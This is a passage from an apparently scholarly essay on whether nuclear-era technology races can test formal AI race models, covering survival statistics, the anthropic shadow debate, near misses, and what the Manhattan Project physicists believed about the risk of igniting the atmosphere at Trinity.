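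Powell, in *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies* (1999), defends the first two as a normal stage of research, arguing that modellers usually work through a series of models and that the early ones can be valuable without systematic tests. Important ideas in non-mathematical work also often first appear with a brief illustration or a single "plausibility probe". Powell was replying to Stephen Walt, who had found that about 40% of formal articles in four major international relations journals contained systematic tests. Walt took this figure to show that testing was not central to formal work, and Powell took it to show the opposite.

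Lorentzen and colleagues give a good example of choosing a case to test a model. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts that the rich will fear redistribution in any democracy with high inequality. Dunning's model predicts that they will not if the country also has plentiful natural resources, because the government can then pay for public spending without taxing them. The models disagree only about unequal, resource-rich countries, so only such a country can test one against the other. Dunning studied one, Venezuela, and found that its elites had not objected to generous public spending while oil revenue was high.

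Armstrong's model and Stafford's both allow a hostile laggard to gamble, so an episode in which a laggard gambled would fit either model. Their predictions can differ once the laggard catches up, so a race in which the gap never closed cannot help us choose between them, however well documented it is.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, the most popular example. Some are detailed studies of particular episodes, treaties or periods, some compare nuclear technology with fields such as aviation and biotechnology, and others use the analogy more loosely to frame an argument or motivate a proposal. Hatz finds that the analogy mainly supplies strategic concepts, warnings about what will not work, and precedents that make radical proposals respectable.

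The looser uses of history in Hatz's review are illustrations by the definitions above, although Hatz does not sort the works into illustrations, plausibility checks and tests. The review includes work by Stafford and colleagues because it combines ideas from nuclear arms races and patent races. Nuclear history helped to build a model there rather than to check one. The detailed historical studies come closer to plausibility checks. Ord, for instance, found that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and concluded that an AI project could not count on secrecy to keep its rivals far behind while it worked on safety at the last moment. That is evidence about whether a leader can protect its lead, an important assumption in race models, but it comes from one project.

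Of the studies Hatz describes, Ding's comes closest to a test. Ding compared cases in which the United States did and did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and identified the complexity of the technology and the level of trust as the main influences on whether it did. The comparison includes failures as well as successes, so it could have shown that the proposed causes didn't matter. But the study concerns cooperation on safety, and provides little evidence about whether rivals cut safety to win.

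The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, shows the risk of drawing lessons from a case without comparing explanations. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and infer that no rival will accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure to a broader set of causes: Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. If secrecy or domestic politics were the main causes, a fairer plan might have failed too, and the lesson for AI would be different. The plan's failure alone cannot show which explanation is right, but Soviet records of the decision might.

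Hatz's review includes only works that make recommendations about AI, so it cannot rule out that a purely historical study has tested a race model against nuclear history. But Hatz describes none of the included works as a test of a formal model, and several of them warn about the limits of a single case and of biased records.

To test a race model, a historical case has to fit the model's assumptions about rivals, prizes and shared danger. The atomic bomb could therefore be a good test of Armstrong's model even if it is a poor guide to AI. Critics of the nuclear analogy often object that AI is software with many uses, developed largely by private firms, while nuclear weapons are physical objects that states built for one purpose. Those differences matter less for testing the model than for deciding whether to copy a nuclear institution. Finding out whether the model also describes the AI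 race requires evidence about AI developers.

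## The record of survival and near misses

The simplest evidence from past technology races is that none of them killed everyone. This seems to show that such races are fairly safe, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many races there have been and on whether survivors can learn anything from having survived, which philosophers dispute.

### What a few survivals can rule out

Suppose every race carries the same chance p of a shared catastrophe, independent of the other races. The chance that n races all pass safely is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject a value of p if it would have made the observed record less than 5% likely. For five safe races, that rules out only values above about 45%. A risk of 40% per race would still produce five safe races about 8% of the time.

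| Races without catastrophe | Highest risk per race that the record allows (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

There have been far fewer than 59 races that could have ruined every competitor. A modeller might list five: the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, ballistic missiles, the race to orbit and biological weapons. Leaving out missiles and the race to orbit, where a failed launch mostly hurt one side, would cut the list to three and raise the limit to 63%. The races were also not independent, since the same two superpowers ran most of them, often with the same officials and rules. If the outcomes of all five were perfectly correlated, they would count as one race, and the limit would be 95%.

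The right conclusion also depends on how sure someone was beforehand. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, the blogger Dynomight (2024) imagines a person in late 1962 who puts the chance of nuclear war at 1% a year, then sees 62 years pass without one. The estimate should fall to about 0.64% if the 1% was a rough average of possibilities between 0% and 5%, but only to 0.99% if it was a firm figure. Sixty-two years without nuclear war are weak evidence about a risk of this size, because a constant 1% annual risk would produce them more than half the time.

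### Survivorship bias and the anthropic shadow

These calculations treat survival as an ordinary observation. One objection is that they suffer from survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only from cases that survived it. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), the statistician Abraham Wald first described the bias in 1943 in work on damaged wartime aircraft. The planes that returned had holes only in places where a hit was survivable.

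If a catastrophe would kill everyone, all observers are survivors. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that no one could observe because they would have left no observers. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, illustrates its effect with a single period of the past. A huge volcanic eruption occurs in that period with probability P, and humanity survives an eruption with probability Q. Given that humans exist today, the probability that the eruption occurred is

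PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 1/11, or 9%, although the true chance was 50%. Ćirković concludes that people who rely on the past would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) apply this reasoning to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. They argue that we systematically underestimate the frequency of events that would leave no observers. If an event would certainly kill everyone, they think we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

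Suppose that every technology race carries a 10% risk of killing everyone under one hypothesis and a 50% risk under another, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. The chance of surviving five races is 0.9⁵, or 59%, at the lower risk and 0.5⁵, or 3%, at the higher. By Bayes' rule, five survivals favour the lower risk by about 19 to 1, which raises its probability from 50% to 95%. In the extreme form of the shadow argument, anyone who asks the question must have survived. Survival then has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, and the probability of the lower risk stays at 50%.

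### Thomas's objection

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) defends the ordinary update. In Thomas's view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had different evidence.

Thomas imagines an angler whose net has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, but this is no evidence about whether there are smaller fish, because the net could not have held them. The shadow argument treats survivors like this angler. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are strong evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one.

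The same is true of survivorship bias. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, their not having died of a heart attack is no evidence for the diet. But if the researcher chose ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reached 100, that would be good evidence.

To find out which version resembles humanity's situation, Thomas starts with a case that nobody disputes and changes one detail at a time:

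- Someone flips a coin many times. The share of heads is a good estimate of the coin's chance of landing heads.
- A dog watches and sometimes barks when it sees heads, but this time it never barks. For someone who has counted the heads, the silence adds nothing, because the coin's bias affects the barking only through the number of heads.
- Eruptions on Earth replace heads, and eruptions that end all life replace barks. A Martian keeps the count. The Martian was never in danger and should reason as the coin-flipper did.
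- A human who knows the same history replaces the Martian. The human also knows "I am the human", but that is no more likely at one rate of eruptions than at another.

By this reasoning, a Martian who watched Earth survive five races would favour the 10% risk by 19 to 1, and so should a human. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, makes the related point that the logic of selection is the same for any set of things, whether or not they are observers.

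Thomas also explains what is wrong with the factor of 5.5. If the true chance of an eruption is 1/2 per period, and life survives only a tenth of eruptions, a planet that still has life will typically have had eruptions in about 1/11 of its periods. This calculation is correct, but it derives the expected frequency from a known chance. Historians have to estimate the chance from the frequency they observe, so they also have to count survival as evidence.

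Suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, which life survived. The table compares a chance of 1/11 per period with a chance of 1/2.

| Evidence | Chance it favours |
|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven periods | 1/11, by about 281 to 1 |
| Given survival, there was only one eruption | 1/2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

One head in eleven coin flips would also favour 1/11 by 72 to 1, so survivors can use the observed frequency as if there were no shadow. Thomas thinks defenders of the shadow focus on the evidence in the middle row and neglect the much stronger evidence in the top row.

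Thomas expects one step to remain controversial. The coin-flipper and the Martian both match their confidence to known chances, so they are 50% confident of heads when its chance is 50%. But if an event affects how many people ever live, learning which person one is can change how likely one should think the event is. A person's confidence then cannot match the chance both before and after learning this. Thomas keeps the matching rule for people who know who they are, and does not require it for someone who has no idea who they are.

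### The reply from other planets

Other philosophers prefer explicit rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their world. Under the self-indication assumption, they also treat worlds with more observers as more likely to be their own. In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Jessica Taylor applies both rules to a world in which a cold war carries either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction. Before the cold war, the two rules give different odds. For someone living after it, both favour the lower risk by 90 to 1.

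Taylor's example has only one inhabited planet. The strongest reply to Thomas assumes that there are many, so some will survive five races whatever the risk, and it is unsurprising that someone is alive to observe this. Lukas Finnveden raised this possibility in the comments on Rose's (2024) forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, which has the same title as Thomas's paper. Finnveden compared a 50% risk with a 10% risk after one survival. With one planet, the self-sampling rule lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 35.7%. With two planets, it lowers it to 38.5%, so survival is still evidence for the lower risk, but slightly weaker evidence.

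The difference is larger with five races and a very large number of planets. Suppose that every planet faces the same risk, that equal numbers of people live before the first race and after each one survived, and that history then ends. Self-sampling favours the 10% risk by about 8 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. Another commenter, Trammell, explained to Finnveden why such gaps arise. If the risk is high, few people live at late stages, so a larger share of people live early. Under the self-sampling rule, someone living before the first race should therefore already favour the 50% risk, by 2.4 to 1 in this example. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in history that history will probably be short. The five survivals then shift the odds toward the 10% risk by the full factor of 19.

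The shadow returns in full only with a particular reference class, the group from which a person imagines being picked at random. If the class contains only people whose planets have come through exactly five races, all its members are survivors, so their survival is no evidence of whether the risk was high or low. Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for such a class, and Finnveden thought it strange to assume one. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue that the choice of class does not affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough for the question, though so far they support this with informal arguments rather than a general proof. By their standard, a class of only survivors is too small for a question about survival.

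Betting gives another reason to accept the ordinary update. Suppose that 1,000 planets face a 10% risk per race and another 1,000 face a 50% risk. After five races, about 590 of the low-risk planets and 31 of the high-risk ones remain. If the survivors on every remaining planet bet that their risk is low, those on about 95% of the planets win. Will Howard, another commenter on Rose's post, argued that survivors of a potentially fatal game should not trust their record. He then simulated the game, found that the ordinary update gave the best strategy, and withdrew the objection.

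Turchin (2022) still defends the anthropic shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon*. He argues that all habitable planets share some minimum level of hidden danger, so no observer could expect to live on a planet without it. This argument may matter for threats to life over billions of years of evolution, but it is less relevant to technology races, because people existed before the first one.

### Disasters that leave survivors

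Survivorship bias would not completely hide most of the disasters in question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* emphasises that the collapse of civilisation does not imply human extinction. If the first atomic test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have been left to record it, but most nuclear wars and laboratory leaks would leave many people who could. In Taylor's essay, Michael Vassar points out that people would rebuild after a nuclear war. If such wars were likely, we should expect to find evidence of one in our past.

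In *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*, Reed (2022) argues that nuclear war would partly hide how likely it was by leaving fewer people to observe it. Reed assumes many parallel worlds, and that a global nuclear war would reduce a world's population by 95%. If half the worlds had such a war, about 95% of people would live in the other half. Even if 95% of worlds had one, about half of all people would live in worlds that escaped. Reed concludes that people who find no nuclear war in their past cannot infer that one was unlikely.

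Under Reed's formula, a past without nuclear war favours the hypothesis that 10% of worlds had one over the hypothesis that 95% did, but only by about 2 to 1. The ordinary update gives 18 to 1. The two differ because Reed samples only from people alive in the 2020s, which is again a reference class restricted to one date. Even if we accept that sampling, the gap nearly vanishes for smaller disasters. For a laboratory leak that killed 1% of people, Reed's formula gives almost the full 18 to 1.

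### Counting near misses

Near misses, events that could have led to catastrophe but did not, are much more common than catastrophes, so they might provide more evidence about the risk. Reed discusses four from the nuclear age, and the type of evidence differs among three of them.

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb parachuted into a tree, and the other hit farmland at about 700 miles per hour and broke apart. According to Reed, both had partially armed. Investigators could examine the wreckage, but the wreckage alone does not show how likely an explosion was.

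On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American forces trapped the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. Reed writes that most of the crew wanted to fire it but that one officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped them. The evidence for such a dispute is what the men on board later said, and witnesses can misremember who wanted to fire.

In January 1995, a US-Norwegian scientific rocket followed a path like that of a nuclear missile. Reed reports that President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to retaliate against the United States. Others could confirm the launch and its path, but how close Yeltsin came to retaliating depends on what he was thinking.

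Reed's fourth case is an accident at a missile site in Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. A worker dropped a wrench, which struck a Titan II missile, and the missile exploded hours later. The explosion threw out the missile's nine-megaton warhead, which did not detonate.

Reed admits that nobody knows the odds in these cases and treats each as a coin flip, which gives a 6% chance of surviving all four. Four survivals cannot refute this guess, because they exclude only risks above 53% per event. Near misses show how often danger arose, but not how likely each was to end in disaster.

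As lists of near misses get longer, the combined risk they imply becomes hard to believe. If each near miss had a 25% chance of causing nuclear war, the chance of surviving ten would be 6%, and the chance of surviving twenty would be 0.3%. The world may have been that lucky, but a more likely explanation is that 25% is too high. Surviving ten near misses is about 15 times as likely if each had a 2% chance of causing war as it is if each had a 25% chance.

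The other explanation is that the events were not independent. Suppose all ten tested the same hidden safeguard, and there was a 25% chance it never worked. Each event would have had a 25% chance of causing war, but the chance of surviving all ten would have been 75%, because the safeguard would either have worked every time or failed at the first event. Multiplying the ten survival probabilities would wrongly give about 6%.

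Counts of near misses vary with what people include. Reed analyses four cases but also mentions thousands of nuclear accidents. People call an event a near miss only if it went badly wrong, so lists tend to leave out false alarms that the first check caught. They therefore exaggerate how often the last safeguard was the only one that worked. Hindsight can also distort estimates of the odds in either direction. Someone who knows that no war followed may think that none could have, while someone retelling the story may dwell on the most frightening moment and omit the checks that remained.

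Secrecy makes the count of near misses too low, and more so for some countries than others. Two of Reed's four cases are accidents on American soil, where a crashed bomber or an exploding missile is hard to hide. A similar accident at a closed Soviet base might have stayed secret. A country may therefore have more known near misses just because it was more open.

### Luck and safeguards

People who agree that an event was dangerous may still disagree about why it ended safely. General Lee Butler, a former head of US Strategic Command, credited "some combination of skill, luck, and divine intervention", and suspected that divine intervention was the largest part. Reed considers two other explanations, nuclear deterrence and high safety standards, and finds neither sufficient. Those who emphasise luck point out that some disasters were only narrowly avoided, as on B-59, where one man's refusal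 prevented one. Those who credit safeguards can answer that his refusal was itself a safeguard if the rules required several officers to agree.

Accidents test this dispute better than alerts do. Reed assumes that an accidental nuclear explosion in the United States would have led to global catastrophe. If it had remained a local disaster, nearly everyone would have survived to record it, so an anthropic shadow could not explain the absence of such explosions from the record. Reed reports that no such explosion has occurred on American soil. If even a thousand independent accidents there could have caused one, the record would rule out a risk above about 0.3% per accident. This suggests that safeguards mostly explain why ordinary accidents did not cause nuclear explosions. But most accidents were probably much milder than Goldsboro or Damascus, so the risk in the few worst cases may have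 been far higher.

### What survival implies for race models

The record of survival is evidence about how high the risk was, but most predictions of race models are about what raises or lowers it. The record can still rule out some extreme claims. In Armstrong's model, two teams that know each other's capabilities face an average risk of 67% when enmity is 0.5 and corner-cutting counts for a lot. Five such races would all end safely only 0.4% of the time, so past races probably did not fit those assumptions. But a modeller can reply that capability mattered more than corner-cutting in the past. If capability dominates (μ = 3), the same model gives a risk of 16%, and five races would all end safely about 42% of the time.

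To test a directional prediction, a historian needs outcomes that vary. If three of the five races were between bitter enemies and two were between milder rivals, the absence of disasters would rule out only risks above 63% for the bitter enemies and above 78% for the milder rivals. Enmity could have tripled the risk, reduced it or had no effect. Governments also chose which races to enter, so these races may not be typical. Even if we knew the exact risk in every race, we would not know how much of it came from racing, since a laboratory with no rivals can also leak a pathogen.

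Near misses vary, so a historian could compare how often they occurred in tense and calm periods, provided that secrecy was similar in both. The B-59 incident happened at the height of a crisis, which fits the prediction that hostility raises risk. The 1995 alert fits less well because it came after the Cold War.

All four of Reed's cases arose from weapons that states had already built and kept ready for use, not from rivals hurrying to finish an invention. Racing could still have contributed if it led a government to deploy a weapon with a known fault. Reed writes that the designer of the Damascus warhead had identified it as particularly unstable. To blame the race for that danger, a historian would need evidence that officials kept the warhead in service because they feared falling behind the Soviet Union.

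## Documents and memories of how large a risk people thought they ran

Survival and near misses are evidence of how dangerous past races were, but testing a race model requires knowing how large a risk the competitors thought they were running when they made their choices. Their decision to go ahead does not show that they thought the risk was tiny.

### Why behaviour does not reveal risk belief

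Suppose a decision-maker goes ahead whenever the probability they assign to disaster, p, multiplied by the loss, L, is smaller than the expected gain, G. An observer who sees only this decision learns that pL < G, which many combinations of p, L and G satisfy.

For the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, we can count gains and losses in lives. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time.

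| Believed chance that the test kills everyone | Lives the bomb must be expected to save to justify the test |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any number |
| 3 in a million | More than 6,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | More than 230,000 |
| 1 in 100 | More than 23 million |

An official who held any of the first three beliefs would go ahead if they expected the bomb to save a million lives. An official who held the fourth would make the same choice if they thought that a Nazi victory would kill 50 million people and that only the bomb could prevent it.

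Observing more decisions can narrow the range for the expected loss, pL, but it doesn't separate the probability p from the size of the loss L. If the same official goes ahead for a gain of a million lives but refuses for a gain of 100,000, then pL lies between those figures. The official might think the risk is 1 in 10,000 and count only people now alive, or might think it is 1 in 100,000 and count the loss as ten times larger because they care about future generations. The expected loss is 230,000 lives in both cases.

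When officials have a rival, it is even harder to tell from their decision to run a test how risky they thought it was. If they are sure that an enemy will soon run the same test, they may think their own adds no danger, and go ahead even if they consider the risk high. Historians therefore have to rely on what people wrote and said about the risk.

### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere is the best-documented example. It arose in July 1942, when J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. They were discussing whether the heat of a fission bomb could start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller asked whether it could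 also start fusion in nitrogen in the air. If each reaction heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the burning might spread around the world.

Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what followed in a 1991 interview, transcribed in the journalist John Horgan's article *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called ignition "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated that it was "incredibly unlikely", which soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Teller later asked Konopinski to study the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) gives a similar sequence and adds that some of the group never took the idea seriously.

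How large a risk the physicists thought they ran changed a great deal during one summer. Anyone who cites their fear as evidence about the race needs to say whether they mean the fear before or after Bethe's calculation.

Both accounts depend on later recollections. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the subject in 1943, which would be better evidence of what they believed during the war, but they did not publish it. Bethe's memory was imperfect. He told Horgan that Compton had discussed the danger in an interview in about 1947 or 1948, but the interview appeared in 1959.

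Shortly before the Trinity test, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe said that Fermi did not believe it could and wanted to relieve the tension. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, also treats the bets as a joke. But *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection as a sign that some physicists were less sure than Bethe. In Ulam's version, Fermi said that ignition would take a miracle, and put the chance of a miracle at about 10%. Ulam also described this as a joke. The remark shows that people at the site knew about the fear, but it is not evidence that Fermi thought there was a 10% chance of killing everyone.

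When James Conant, a chemist who helped to run American wartime research, watched the Trinity test in July 1945, the flash was so bright and lasted so long that his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire. His reaction is good evidence that the idea had not disappeared by then, but it doesn't show how likely he had thought ignition was beforehand. If he had put the chance at one in a million, and such a flash was 10,000 times as likely if the air was burning, seeing it should have raised his estimate to about 1%, which is high enough to be frightening.

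Bethe told Horgan that the danger never crossed his mind that day. He worried that the initiator, a component he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* describes a storm as the safety problem that complicated the schedule in the last hours.

### Letters and reports after the test

On 31 October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon that he wanted to build. He said there was "not the remotest possibility" of it igniting the atmosphere. He thought the risks had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts. The letter is valuable evidence because Teller had raised the problem himself and was writing only three months after the test. But he was arguing for a new weapon, and admitting past doubts made his present confidence more persuasive. Also, a risk "greater"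 than one he considered practically zero could still have been minute.

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, wrote to Bethe in March 1946 because he worried that a planned underwater bomb test might start fusion in the water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but argued that nobody could imagine everything that might happen in conditions so far beyond past experience. He thought the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" was very weak. His main concern was that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had relied on flimsy evidence. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the military head of the bomb project, but it is not clear that it changed anything. The letter is also little evidence of what people believed at Trinity, since Bridgman was an outsider writing about a different test.

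In a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946, LA-602, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the energy that nitrogen fusion would add to very hot air with the energy the air would lose, mainly as radiation from its electrons. If the losses are greater at every temperature, the burning dies out.

The Los Alamos physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger of igniting the atmosphere. They assumed that every sufficiently violent collision caused fusion and that each fusion released the largest plausible amount of energy. Even then, the energy losses were always at least 1.6 times the gains. The margin was that narrow only at temperatures of billions of degrees, and a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius that hot. This would have taken roughly a hundred million times the usable energy that the Trinity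 bomb released.

At the end of the report, however, the three physicists left open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They asked for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they gave no estimate of the risk and no result from which to derive one.

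These last lines are poor evidence of what the physicists believed on the morning of the test. They wrote them 13 months later, with much larger bombs in mind, and scientists often end a paper by asking for more research. The bomb project's official history similarly calls ignition impossible by "science and common sense", but then allows that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the earth remains.

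### Compton's three in a million

The only precise figure appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". The calculated figure was slightly lower, so the work continued. Horgan's article misreports the threshold as one in three million, which is a ninth as large.

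Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. Polborn calls the idea of such an exact limit "pure fantasy", because in any one model of the explosion the atmosphere either ignites or does not. The uncertainty is about whether the physicists chose the right model. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had not seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones.

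Kent infers that Compton probably did give Buck the figure, since he never publicly corrected her and had his reputation to protect. But Kent notes that Buck's article caused no controversy, so Compton had little reason to respond. In 1976, Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. But in 2000, he told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", which implies that Buck had reported it correctly.

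If Compton did give the figure of three in a million, it is better evidence of the risk he was willing to accept than of the risk he thought existed. But accepting even that risk conflicts with his 1956 memoir, which Polborn quotes. There Compton wrote that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to "run a chance" of ending humanity. Taken literally, this rules out accepting any risk of that outcome.

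Experts can also write down a tolerance for risk that they do not hold. Kent describes how physicists assessing a new particle collider at Brookhaven calculated upper limits on the chance that it would destroy the Earth. They wrote that limits as high as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suspects that they were confused, and they removed the wording after he criticised it. They were writing a technical paper on this subject in peacetime, so a number that a journalist reported 14 years after the event deserves less trust than theirs.

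### Bethe's denials

In 1975, the radiation physicist Horace Dudley used Buck's figure to warn that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the air or the sea. Bethe replied in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory showed that no explosion could ignite the Earth's atmosphere or oceans. An ocean would need about 20 times its actual share of deuterium, and even then igniting it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

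Bethe's 1976 statement is about physics, not about what anyone believed in 1945. His 1991 interview with Horgan is better evidence of belief. Horgan suggested that Bethe had been "completely certain" at Trinity, and Bethe agreed. The words were Horgan's, and Bethe had spent years trying to stop a story he considered nonsense, but his certainty is still believable because he had done the first calculation himself.

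| Date | Source | Implied chance of ignition at Trinity | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1945 | Conant's reaction | Above zero, with no figure | The shock of the flash |
| October 1945 | Teller's letter to Fermi | Higher than for a hydrogen bomb, which he put at practically zero | He wanted to build the hydrogen bomb |
| August 1946 | LA-602 | "Distant", if the authors thought the same in 1945 | Scientific caution; larger bombs in mind |
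| 1959 | Compton, as told by Buck | Slightly under 3 in a million | A second-hand account of an old memory |
| 1976 | Bethe's reply to Dudley | Zero | He wanted to end a public scare |
| 1991 | Bethe's interview with Horgan | Zero | Hindsight; a leading question |

Much of this variation probably reflects real differences in what people believed, as well as faulty memories. Bethe, who had done the calculation, seems to have had no doubts, while Compton and Conant, who had not, were less sure. Race models usually treat each side as one actor with a single belief about the risk, so a modeller applying one to Trinity would have to decide whose belief to use.

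### Whether political leaders knew

The American president may never have heard of the danger, although he had the authority to stop the project and his estimate of the risk would be the natural one to use. Oppenheimer took the matter to Compton, a fellow physicist. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote about the episode in his 2017 book *The Doomsday Machine* and found no evidence that the scientists ever raised it with civilian leaders. If they did not, we cannot infer from the government's support for the bomb how it weighed this risk.

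Emery-Xu and colleagues write in a modelling paper that Teller privately urged the US government to delay development so that physicists could do more calculations and tests. They cite no source, and the claim does not fit the accounts by Bethe and Ord, who both describe Teller raising the problem with his colleagues and quickly accepting their answer. Oppenheimer took it further, but neither Bethe nor Ord describes him asking the government for a delay. Modellers should not use this claim without better evidence.

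Emery-Xu and colleagues also write that Teller and his colleagues remained worried until after the test, and Stafford and colleagues describe the physicists as worried until the test. Conant's reaction and Teller's letter give this some support, but Bethe's account contradicts it as a description of the whole group. The difference matters because Emery-Xu and colleagues use the test as an example of the United States putting less weight on safety as it got closer to having the bomb. The test does not show this if the physicists went ahead because they thought they had ruled out the danger.

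In Germany, the warning apparently reached Hitler. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain whether a nuclear chain reaction would remain under control. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the earth becoming a glowing star. Ord notes that the Germans worried about runaway fission, not fusion in the air.

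Polborn takes Speer to mean that fear of setting the globe on fire contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb. The longer passage Ord quotes supports this reading less strongly. Speer wrote that his reports confirmed Hitler's existing view that there was little to gain from the project, and that Hitler sometimes joked about scientists setting the globe on fire. Inside Science attributes Germany's loss of interest largely to logistical problems. Since a low expected gain would have been enough to stop the project, the German decision does not show how much the danger mattered.

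### The chance that the calculation was wrong

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about 2.5 times as powerful as the designers had calculated, according to Polborn, or three times according to Ord, who gives the expected yield as 5 megatons. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but it contributed more energy than the other form.

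Ord uses this mistake to question the confidence of the earlier physicists. The Bravo designers had spent longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion, yet they still overlooked an important reaction. A sound estimate of risk has to allow for such mistakes:

risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

Suppose the argument against ignition is 99% likely to be sound, and that the risk is zero if it is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed. The overall risk is then 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. Replacing Bethe's zero with Compton's figure would raise the total only to about 1.3 in 100,000, so most of the risk would still come from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

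A Bravo-sized error of 2.5 times would have wiped out the narrowest margin in LA-602, where losses were only 1.6 times gains. Even then, the Trinity bomb would have been far too weak to heat enough air, which was the other obstacle to ignition. The Bravo designers were also trying to predict the yield accurately, so they could err in either direction, while LA-602 was based on assumptions chosen to overstate the danger. Polborn suggests that a more realistic estimate of the risk might have been about 1%. Bravo does not justify the probabilities needed to reach that figure, such as a 10% chance that the argument was flawed and a 10% chance of ignition if it was.

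Bravo is also famous because weapons physicists miscalculated its yield. Estimating how often they made such errors would require comparing predicted and actual yields for all the tests, including those that went as expected.

Ord's criticism of the process is more convincing. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the physicists had a reason to want a reassuring answer, because they believed their country needed the bomb. Ord suggests that the project could have asked one group to make the strongest case against proceeding and another to analyse the problem independently. The essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* describes the episode as an admirable example of care during a wartime race. Both descriptions can be true, because the physicists checked a strange idea seriously but less thoroughly than they could have without a war.

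No surviving statement gives the probability the physicists assigned to a mistake in their own reasoning. Teller's remark about extrapolation and the last lines of LA-602 suggest that they had considered that they might be wrong. A race model needs this probability because a decision-maker who takes the danger seriously would count it as part of the risk.

### Whether the size of the catastrophe mattered

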